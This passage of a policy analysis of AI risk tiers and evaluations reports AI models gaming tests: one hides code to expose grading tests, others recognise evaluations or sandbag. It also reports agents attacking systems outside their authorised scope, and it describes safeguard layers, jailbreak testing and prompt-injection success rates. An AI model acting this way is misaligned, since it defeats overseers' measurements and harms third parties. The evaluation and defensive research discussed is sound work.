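A buffer of σ only cancels under-elicitation of σ, so the error rates are the same as with perfect elicitation and no buffer. If testers improve their elicitation but keep the old buffer, they restrict half of the models that lie 2σ below the threshold (bottom row). A developer therefore needs a rough estimate of u to choose a sensible k. More precise tests reduce both false alarms and misses. If σ halves while the distances in the fourth row stay fixed, false alarms fall from 16% to 2.3% and misses almost disappear.

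Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that a developer check whether the average measured uplift (the extra help a model gives) is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of its confidence interval is. Using the average leaves no buffer. Using the upper end of a 95% interval is almost the same as adding a buffer of 2σ, because it lies 1.96σ above the measured value. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they want a larger sample.

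A confidence interval accounts for noise but not for imperfect elicitation. A model exactly at the threshold has a 2.5% chance of passing the upper-end rule under perfect elicitation, but a 17% chance if elicitation understates its capability by one standard error (u = σ). Raman and colleagues recommend a wider margin for open-weight models, for example a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert, because a developer cannot withdraw such a model after release.

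Caputo and colleagues argue that buffers should match the measurement error in each domain, grow in the higher tiers, and shrink only when a developer meets a higher burden of proof. It is hard to check whether a buffer meets these conditions when the company does not give its size. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a framework that uses Critical Capability Levels, Google DeepMind's term, for this. The framework allows the developer to test more often or adjust its alert threshold if the "safety buffer is no longer adequate", but does not explain what the buffer is or what determines how often the tests run.

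### When to restrict a model on incomplete evidence

How much evidence should a developer need before it restricts a model? The answer depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that the model is over the threshold, B the benefit lost by restricting a harmless model, and L the loss from leaving a dangerous one in the lower tier. Restricting has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, and not restricting has an expected cost of pL. Restricting is therefore cheaper when

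p > B/(B + L)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should restrict when p is above 50%. If under-classification is 20 times as bad (L = 20B), it should restrict when p is above 1/21, or about 5%.

This is the reasoning behind a precautionary rating. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, without establishing that either model had crossed its threshold. With L = 20B, a company would be right to do this even if it thought the model was probably harmless. Under Toh and Jain's scheme, a regulator can similarly place a system one tier higher provisionally, until its developer supplies evidence of safety. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold, but found it increasingly hard to rule out a crossing with confidence. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks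 anyway.

A passing score may not lower p enough to justify leaving a model unrestricted. In a group of 100 models, for example, 10 might lie σ above the threshold and 90 might lie 2σ below it. If testing under-elicits every model by σ and there is no buffer, five of the dangerous models and nearly all of the harmless ones will pass. A model that passes therefore still has about a 5.3% chance of being dangerous, which is just high enough to justify restricting it when L = 20B.

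With a buffer of 2σ, the chance that a passing model is dangerous drops to 0.3%. The developer would restrict about 14 harmless models along with nearly all the dangerous ones, so most of the restricted models would be harmless. But the total expected loss would still fall from about 100B to 19B. In this example, the buffer reduces that loss whenever L is more than about three times B.

The rule assumes that restriction prevents the whole loss. If safeguards prevent only half of it, L/2 replaces L in the formula, and the cut-off for L = 20B rises from about 5% to 9%. The higher cut-off would be a poor reason to release the model without safeguards, since a stronger restriction might prevent more of the loss.

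*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the same trade-off without the formula. It recommends a larger margin of safety where harm is more serious and harder to reverse. It cites Dutch nuclear rules, which cap the annual probability of an accident that kills 10 people at one in 100,000, and of one that kills 100 people at one in 10 million. The limit is 100 times stricter for ten times as many deaths, so the rules in effect treat L as growing with the square of the death toll.

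Other regulators make very different choices. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. B is no easier to settle. Maritime regulators have used company revenue to estimate benefits, but revenue would leave out much of the value of something like a scientific discovery made with AI. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform decisions about AI, not determine them. The formula shows what a decision implies about B and L, but it cannot supply their values.

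### Combining several measures

Toh and Jain's rule gives a system the highest tier that any of four axes indicates. If a harmless system has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each axis, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 19%

The same calculation gives 46% for the twelve dimensions that Liu and colleagues use for company agents. To bring the four-axis figure back to 5%, a regulator would have to cut false alarms on each axis to about 1.3%. Without better tests, this would require smaller buffers, which would lead to more misses.

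Classifying a system by its highest tier on any axis gives some extra protection against under-classification. If each test has a 16% chance of missing a dangerous system, a system that is over the threshold on two axes has only a 2.5% chance of being missed by both tests. But this rule doesn't account for risks that add up across axes. A system just below the threshold on every axis stays in the lower tier, even if its total risk is higher than that of a system just over the threshold on one axis.

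Rocket launches raise the same difficulty. According to Koessler and colleagues, US regulators used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total risk allowed stayed about the same, but a launch can now pose more risk from one hazard if it poses less from another.

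Multiplying the factors has the opposite weakness, because a low value on one can hide a high value on another. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a score of C × A × R, where C is effective training compute, and A (autonomy) and R (reach) are each between 0 and 1. A very capable model in a sandbox could score close to zero because its reach is close to zero. The proposal therefore sets a minimum value of R for capable models and requires a new score whenever a system's reach changes.

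Regulators can also apply measures in sequence. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend compute as an initial filter, with capability tests helping to decide which safeguards a model needs. This reduces false alarms, because a harmless model must be flagged at both stages to be restricted. But a dangerous model escapes if either stage misses it. If the compute filter misses 10% of dangerous models and the later test misses 2.3% of the rest, the scheme misses about 12% overall. A regulator who filters by compute should set the threshold low, since later tests can correct a false alarm but cannot catch a model that nobody sends for testing.

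### Growth between tests

A test result also goes out of date. If capability doubles every four months, then over six months it grows by a factor of

2^(6/4) = 2.8

Measured capability grows by a factor of 1.7 over three months. The growth usually comes from newer models, but better tools and further training can also make an existing model more capable. A buffer below the threshold has to cover this growth, as well as measurement noise and tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability.

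Frequent testing can leave too little time for each round. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and found that the delay had allowed better elicitation. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Under the assumed growth rate, this change multiplies what the buffer must cover by about 1.7, so it makes misses less likely only if the extra time recovers more hidden ability than that. Anthropic's rule of testing again after a fourfold increase in effective compute offers some protection when progress is fast, but not against a jump in ability that needs little compute.

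### Where the threshold lies, and stopping just below it

The calculations so far treat T as the point where real danger begins, but experts disagree about where that point is. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them would ban training runs above a certain amount of total compute, but their limits differ by a factor of 1,000, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Three also set a lower threshold for licensing or monitoring, which varies by the same factor, from 10²² to 10²⁵ operations.

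An error in placing the threshold adds to the errors in the test. If it follows a bell curve of its own, also with standard deviation σ, the combined error has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. The buffer that left a 2.3% chance of a miss then leaves a 7.9% chance.

The right threshold can also change over time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Commission can update the EU's threshold without full parliamentary approval. Heim and Koessler see reasons to move it in either direction. More efficient training favours lowering it. The reasons to raise it are that regulators may learn that models near the threshold pose little risk, and that cheaper computing brings smaller developers under rules meant for large ones. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the compute used for leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the tenfold gap between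 the European threshold and the 2023 American one equals about 20 months of growth.

A fixed threshold gives some developers a reason to stop just short of it. Suppose each doubling of compute is worth $50 million to a developer, and the higher tier costs $20 million in safeguards and delay. If a planned run exceeds the threshold by a factor of less than 2^(20/50), or about 1.3, the developer will shrink it to just below the threshold. Across many developers, this would produce a cluster of models just below the threshold and a gap just above it. Economists call this pattern bunching, and the same reasoning applies to tax bands and to rules that begin at a certain company size.

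Heim and Koessler consider compute thresholds hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute generally gets a less capable and less risky model. This reasoning applies well to a developer who only shrinks a training run, but less well to one who then improves the model by other means. They report that improvements after the main training run can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning usually uses about 1% as much compute as the main run. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold, could then perform like one trained with between 4.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.8 × 10²⁶. Counting the fine-tuning compute, as the AI Act's recitals suggest, would usually still leave the model under the threshold. Only a count of training runs on both sides of the threshold would show whether developers do this.

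Capability thresholds allow a different kind of bunching. A developer can stop trying to elicit more ability once the score approaches T, or can reinterpret T after seeing the result. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* therefore recommends agreeing on the threshold when designing the test. This addresses reinterpretation but doesn't keep a developer from stopping elicitation early, which competition may encourage.

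### Where the assumptions fail for AI

The averaging argument needs independent errors, and tests of the same model often share them. One team may use the same weak prompts or miss the same useful tool in every test. If each pair of tests has a correlation of ρ, the average of n tests has a variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ = 0.5, four tests reduce the standard deviation by about a fifth, whereas four independent tests would halve it. No number of tests could reduce it by more than about 30%. Under the highest-tier rule, if all four axes always err together, the false-alarm rate stays at 5% instead of rising to 19%, but the chance of missing the system that is dangerous on two axes rises from 2.5% to 16%.

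Also, c is not always a fixed property of one model. Raman and colleagues point out that models working together can do more than each can alone, so separate tests may understate the risk of the combination. Bova and colleagues warn that danger may rise slowly with general ability and then suddenly much faster. In that case, a buffer based on past growth would be too small once the faster rise began.

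The most serious problem is that a model may recognise a test and perform differently. Under-elicitation is then no longer constant, because a more capable model may be better at recognising tests and hiding what it can do. If a model always brings its expected score down to 2σ below the threshold T, a test without a buffer misses it 98% of the time, however far its true capability lies above T. With a buffer of 2σ, the test still misses it 50% of the time. A wider buffer would help only if the model did not lower its score further, and it would also restrict more harmless models.

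## Experiments on whether tests put a model in the right tier

The most direct test of whether a model helps people make a biological weapon is to give it to one group of novices but not another, then compare the groups on safer work that needs similar skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind.

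### A laboratory trial with novices

In a trial that ran from June to August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

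The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models completed them, compared with five people without models.

| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

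The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. But the models seemed to help with growing cells, where the people using them succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that a person with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as a person without one, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have somewhat reduced people's chance of success or more than doubled it. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, which would raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 9%.

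These results don't settle which tier the models belonged in, because Anthropic's threshold for known weapons refers to "significant" help but gives no number. If a developer decided that doubling a novice's chance of success was too much, the models would pass on the average of 1.4 but fail on the upper end of the interval, which Raman and colleagues suggest using for a cautious test.

The trial was also too small, because success rates were much lower than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

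Other limits could make the trial overstate or understate the risk. The participants had a stocked laboratory and did the tasks separately, whereas an attacker would have to obtain materials and make the whole process work. But 40% of the group with models never uploaded a picture to one, and more practised users might have got better help. The companies' safety classifiers were switched off, so the trial measured what the models could contribute without that safeguard. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because later models and specialised biology tools make fewer mistakes.

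The trial casts doubt on whether written biology tests measure how much a model helps novices. The leading models outperform experts on several of these tests, yet both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials.

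### The "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic gave this kind of uncertainty as one reason for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that their risk is low, but passing isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a large laboratory trial to help settle the question, but found those results ambiguous too. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

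Hong and colleagues' trial illustrates the delay. The participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and finished on 22 August 2025, and the results appeared on 18 February 2026. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6, so anyone choosing a tier for Opus 4.6 had laboratory evidence mainly about a model three releases older.

Recording intermediate steps could make a future trial more informative without making it longer, since many more people reach those steps than finish. The delay would remain, so a developer that wants to release a model within weeks would still have to rely mostly on tests that run on a computer.

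### How the setup changes a score

Computer-based tests are faster, but their results can depend heavily on choices that have nothing to do with the model. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on programming. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

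GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task it hid code in its submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Leaving them out gave 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400), because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

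Marking a cheat as a failure makes sense if the test is meant to show whether the model can do a programmer's job. For a cybersecurity tier, the same attempt could be evidence of dangerous skill, since the model found and exploited a weakness in a computer system.

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test provided little evidence for it. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

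#### The software around the model

A test harness is the software that passes tasks to a model and returns its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the harness can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a player has to work out. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

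| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was therefore 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other. The higher score cost about $19,000 to produce and the lower one about $26,000. A threshold of 80% would put the same model in different tiers depending on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. With preserved reasoning and condensed conversations, that model finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

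ARC Prize now publishes both scores because the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the other measures a model with the tools its developer built for it. A tier should reflect what people can do with a model in practice, so the stronger setup is the better guide for assigning one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many outlets, including TNW itself, mistakenly mixed the two by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

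ARC-AGI-3 does not decide any model's tier, but the same problem affects tests closer to the thresholds. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) varied how much text a model could read and write while working on a problem. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They ran six models on five benchmarks and added earlier results from two hacking tests.

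Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On a medical benchmark and one of the two programming benchmarks, a higher limit added 0.3 points. In the main hacking test, all ten models were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit.

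Newer models generally made better use of the larger limits. Testers who keep the old limit to make results comparable may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last. This is the under-elicitation in the formula for missed classifications, and if it grows with capability, a buffer of fixed size would gradually stop covering it.

On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 points without that feedback. How realistic such feedback is depends on the danger. A hacker often finds out at once whether an attack has worked, while a novice growing cells may wait days to discover a mistake.

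### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI tests hacking on a more realistic scale with a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

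Many hacking tests check one skill at a time, so finishing the range is important evidence that a model can link skills into a long attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network.

The range leaves out much of what makes a real attack difficult. It has no defenders watching the network and little defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The testers also instructed the model to attack and gave it initial access. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. OpenAI describes its High and Critical cyber levels in terms of better-defended targets, so finishing the range would not show that a model had reached either level.

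A failed test is also hard to interpret. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems it had to get through first, so the test provided little evidence about its ability to attack the equipment.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a later version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six between versions could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the later version finishing Cooling Tower, which the earlier one never did. A developer that tests an early version and releases a later one under the same name may be relying on an outdated result.

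AISI is also running out of difficult tasks. Its set of narrower hacking tasks has only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI keeps the low limit to compare models over time, and acknowledges that the limit understates the models' abilities. It is building harder ranges with active defences.

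### Models that recognise tests

All these experiments rely on a model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) checked whether models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which records came from tests. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

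This measures models' ability when someone asks them the question directly. Li and colleagues did not measure how often models consider the question unprompted, or whether they then act differently. They had to assume that the models answered honestly, and their public records of real use may not resemble any company's traffic. The wording of the questions also affected the results, because a set chosen for one model could understate another's ability.

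Some evidence suggests that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

Another way to measure recognition is to count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this rose from 20% to 80% during training, according to the system card that Li and colleagues cite. *Scheming research*, a summary of work by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, describes a September 2025 study with OpenAI. The study found a form of training that greatly reduced covert misbehaviour, but the models' growing ability to recognise the tests complicated the results. In May 2026 Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of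 test recognition it had seen.

In February 2026, Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo's explanation, quoted in *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (gentic.news), was that the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests but did not take this as evidence that the model was safe.

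A drop in such remarks would also be hard to interpret. According to Forkast, a trade news site, Apollo warned that a lower rate in GPT-5.6 Sol could mean the model recognises tests less often, or only that evaluators can less easily see when it does.

Most of this evidence comes from tests of how a model chooses to behave. Such tests matter for Anthropic's sabotage threshold, but the thresholds for weapons and hacking depend mainly on what a model can do. A model that recognises a test of ability will score lower only if it also deliberately underperforms.

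### Deliberate underperformance

Researchers call this sandbagging. Apollo Research found evidence of it in an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and reported low rates in GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Apollo tests for sandbagging in artificial situations designed to bring it out, so we can't tell from these findings whether it has ever lowered a score that determined a model's tier.

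Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators would notice a model performing below its ability. One team at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests. The other three performed at their full ability but had odd behaviors, such as switching languages, that might arouse suspicion. A second team had to identify which models were underperforming.

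After 160 hours of work, the second team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagged the other three models as underperforming. Reading the models' answers and trying different prompts was especially misleading. Measuring the models' internal activity was more useful, but the odd habits interfered with those measurements too.

The team then had another 80 hours in which it could train the models, and got two of the five right. Training on a single correct example of the task restored both underperformers to full performance. But training also improved some honest models, so the team still struggled to tell them from the underperformers.

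Restoring a model's performance matters more for choosing a tier than finding out why it did badly. A developer could train every model briefly on each dangerous task and use the better score, whether or not the model had been holding back. But training on other tasks did not work, so testers would need at least one correct solution to the right kind of task, which they might not have for an attack or experiment that no expert has yet managed.

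The game was also small, and it used models that the first team had deliberately altered from a single open-weight model. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that underperforms for its own reasons might resist the training. It might also be easier to catch, if its plans appeared in its written reasoning.

In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien recommends that policymakers keep models' reasoning readable, give outside testers standard forms of access, and strengthen safeguards after release. Stronger safeguards would limit the harm from a model that testers had put in too low a tier.

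### Anthropic's shortfalls in 2024, and the case for precaution

That list is now out of date. Written reasoning has become a normal part of testing, and McFadyen and colleagues used a high level of reasoning for every model in their main experiment. They also found that letting a model submit repeatedly and counting its best answer added 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark, which gives some idea of what a test can miss when it allows only one answer. They tested newer models on different tasks, so we can't use these figures to correct Anthropic's old scores.

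Some people reply that a developer doesn't need exact measurements, because it can apply the stronger safeguards whenever it is unsure. If missing a dangerous model is much worse than restricting a harmless one, it hardly matters whether the laboratory trial points to an effect of 1.4 or 2.6. Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support, since the company found that its precautionary use of ASL-3 placed a reasonable burden on it.

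This argument is convincing when a developer knows it is unsure and has affordable safeguards ready. It is weaker in higher tiers. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that its highest security level, SL5, is "currently not possible". A company cannot apply that protection as a precaution, so it has to decide whether the danger is great enough to stop work. Anthropic also found that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

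The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires safety margins as well as rigorous tests that minimise the risk of a model underperforming on purpose (Apollo Research, 2026).

A precautionary rule also needs a trigger, such as the doubt that Anthropic's tests left about Claude Opus 4. A dangerous model can get a clearly low score if testers use a poor harness or a low token limit, or if the model deliberately underperforms. The developer would then see no reason for precaution.

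## Experiments on whether safeguards and closed weights keep tiers apart

Putting a model in the right tier achieves little if the public can get the same help from it as vetted users. Training a separate frontier model for each group would be expensive, so developers often serve both groups the same model and switch off some of its safeguards only for vetted users.

### One model in two tiers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model's release, describes the layers around Astra:

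1. **The model's own refusals.** OpenAI trains Astra to turn down dangerous requests. For accounts it considers risky, it can switch on a stricter setting that also rules out most dual-use work, which helps attackers and defenders alike.
2. **Fast classifiers.** These check whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or hacking. Some of them read the model's internal activity, and in higher-risk uses they can pause an answer while a separate check runs.
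3. **A slower reasoning model.** It reads whatever the fast classifiers flag, decides what kind of harm is involved, if any, and blocks high-risk answers.
4. **A misalignment monitor.** It looks for signs that the model is exceeding the user's instructions, and can pause or end the conversation.
5. **Action against accounts.** OpenAI reviews accounts that repeatedly raise alarms, and can restrict or ban them.

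The two-stage check saves computing power. Suppose the fast classifiers use 1% as much computing power as producing an answer, and the reasoning model uses as much as the answer itself. If the classifiers flag 5% of conversations, the checks add 6% to the total. Sending every conversation to the reasoning model would double it. But a dangerous conversation never reaches the reasoning model if none of the fast classifiers flags it. OpenAI calls the computing power used by its misalignment monitor "significant" but gives no percentage. Constantin put the figure for the company's internal monitoring at about 20%.

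Vetted cybersecurity workers can apply to Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for defenders. Its Daybreak Blue tier removes the system-level cyber guardrails from the general model because, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, they "can also block legitimate defensive work". Daybreak Red offers separate models with extra cyber training. Vetted users remain subject to monitoring, and the highest-risk kinds of help remain prohibited.

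OpenAI measured how often its models completed defensive tasks with and without Daybreak Blue:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving that a flaw can be exploited | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Each model's weights are the same in both settings, so the safeguards account for nearly all of the gap.

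On a harder set of requests, however, the standard version of GPT-5.6 completed 1.5%, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Daybreak Red model, completed 95%, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue access completed 2%. Removing the outer guardrails therefore made almost no difference, because the model still refused these requests.

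The boundary between the public and Daybreak Blue consists mostly of software around the model, while the one between Blue and Red comes largely from how the models were trained. A stolen account or a wrong setting could therefore give an outsider everything in Daybreak Blue at once. Neither would turn GPT-5.6 Sol into GPT-5.6-Cyber, although someone might still use prompts to get Sol to comply with requests it normally refuses.

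### How well the safeguards withstand attack

Those tests used undisguised requests, so OpenAI also tested the models with jailbreaks that other AI models had written. Without outer safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the prompts on high-risk biology and Astra refused 97.3%. The comparison favours Astra because the attacking models had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise those.

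If a model refuses 97.3% of harmful requests and each attempt has an independent 2.7% chance of success, an attacker has about even odds of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI might ban the account first. OpenAI also expects that someone building a biological weapon would need tailored help at many steps, so it worries less about one bad answer than about a universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests.

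OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks in the complete system, using about 200,000 hours on A100-class chips for one part of its automated testing. Known jailbreaks did not produce working exploits, but OpenAI found new ones that drew out some help with exploit development, and then added defences against them. Four private companies also tested the system, with more information about its blocking decisions than a customer would have. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which are based on how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks and how far it weakens the model's skills, so the testers could have obtained some harmful answers without finding a jailbreak that met the criteria. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind.

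Instructions hidden in a web page or file can also make a vetted user's agent act against that user. Gray Swan, a security company, tested this with 1,810 attacks. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios for Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

#### The cost in refused requests

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, measured both kinds of error in the biology safeguards:

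| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1% | 4.7% |

In SecureBio's test, Astra let through about half as many harmful requests but refused nearly five times as many harmless ones. OpenAI's own test of biology refusals found a smaller rise in false refusals, from 1.1% to 2.2%, and a much better result on severe requests, 99.8% of which Astra handled safely. The two tests used different requests, and SecureBio decided for itself which ones a model should refuse. SecureBio also noted that answers that get past the safeguards vary in how dangerous they are.

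Because harmful requests are rare, even a low rate of false refusals can affect many people. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 biology questions are harmful. At SecureBio's rates, Astra would refuse 83 of them along with about 4,700 harmless questions, so 98% of the refused questions would be harmless. The true percentage is probably lower, since test questions tend to be closer than ordinary ones to the boundary between harmless and harmful.

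False refusals are a bigger problem in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often need the same help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders face high refusal rates from all the leading models. OpenAI uses Daybreak to reduce these refusals without loosening the public safeguards.

### The model's own restraint

Vetted users also depend on the agent attacking only the targets they authorised, a safeguard separate from refusing requests. If a company authorises an agent to attack the company's own test server and the agent breaks into a supplier's network instead, the separation has failed even though the user was honest. The classifiers may be off for such a customer, so keeping the agent to authorised targets depends more on the model's own behaviour.

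The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) simulated hard hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Another language model produced the results of every action, so no real systems were at risk. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on.

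Astra went out of scope far less often when the task more explicitly ruled out internet access. In results the institute supplied for OpenAI's system card, it did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the task did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the task more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often asked the user for permission, and sometimes continued after receiving only automated replies.

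Models don't always obey explicit limits, though. In an evaluation that began on 25 July, UK AISI told models which networks they could attack and named several systems they could not. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events in which models exceeded their scope, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. The institute's own account of what appears to be the same exercise lists 122 runs in total, with seven models.

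OpenAI's newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, left an out-of-scope service alone in 99.93% of tests without special safety instructions and in 100% with them, according to OpenAI figures reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, did so in 94.49% of tests without the instructions, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). The failure rate without instructions therefore fell from 5.51% to 0.07%.

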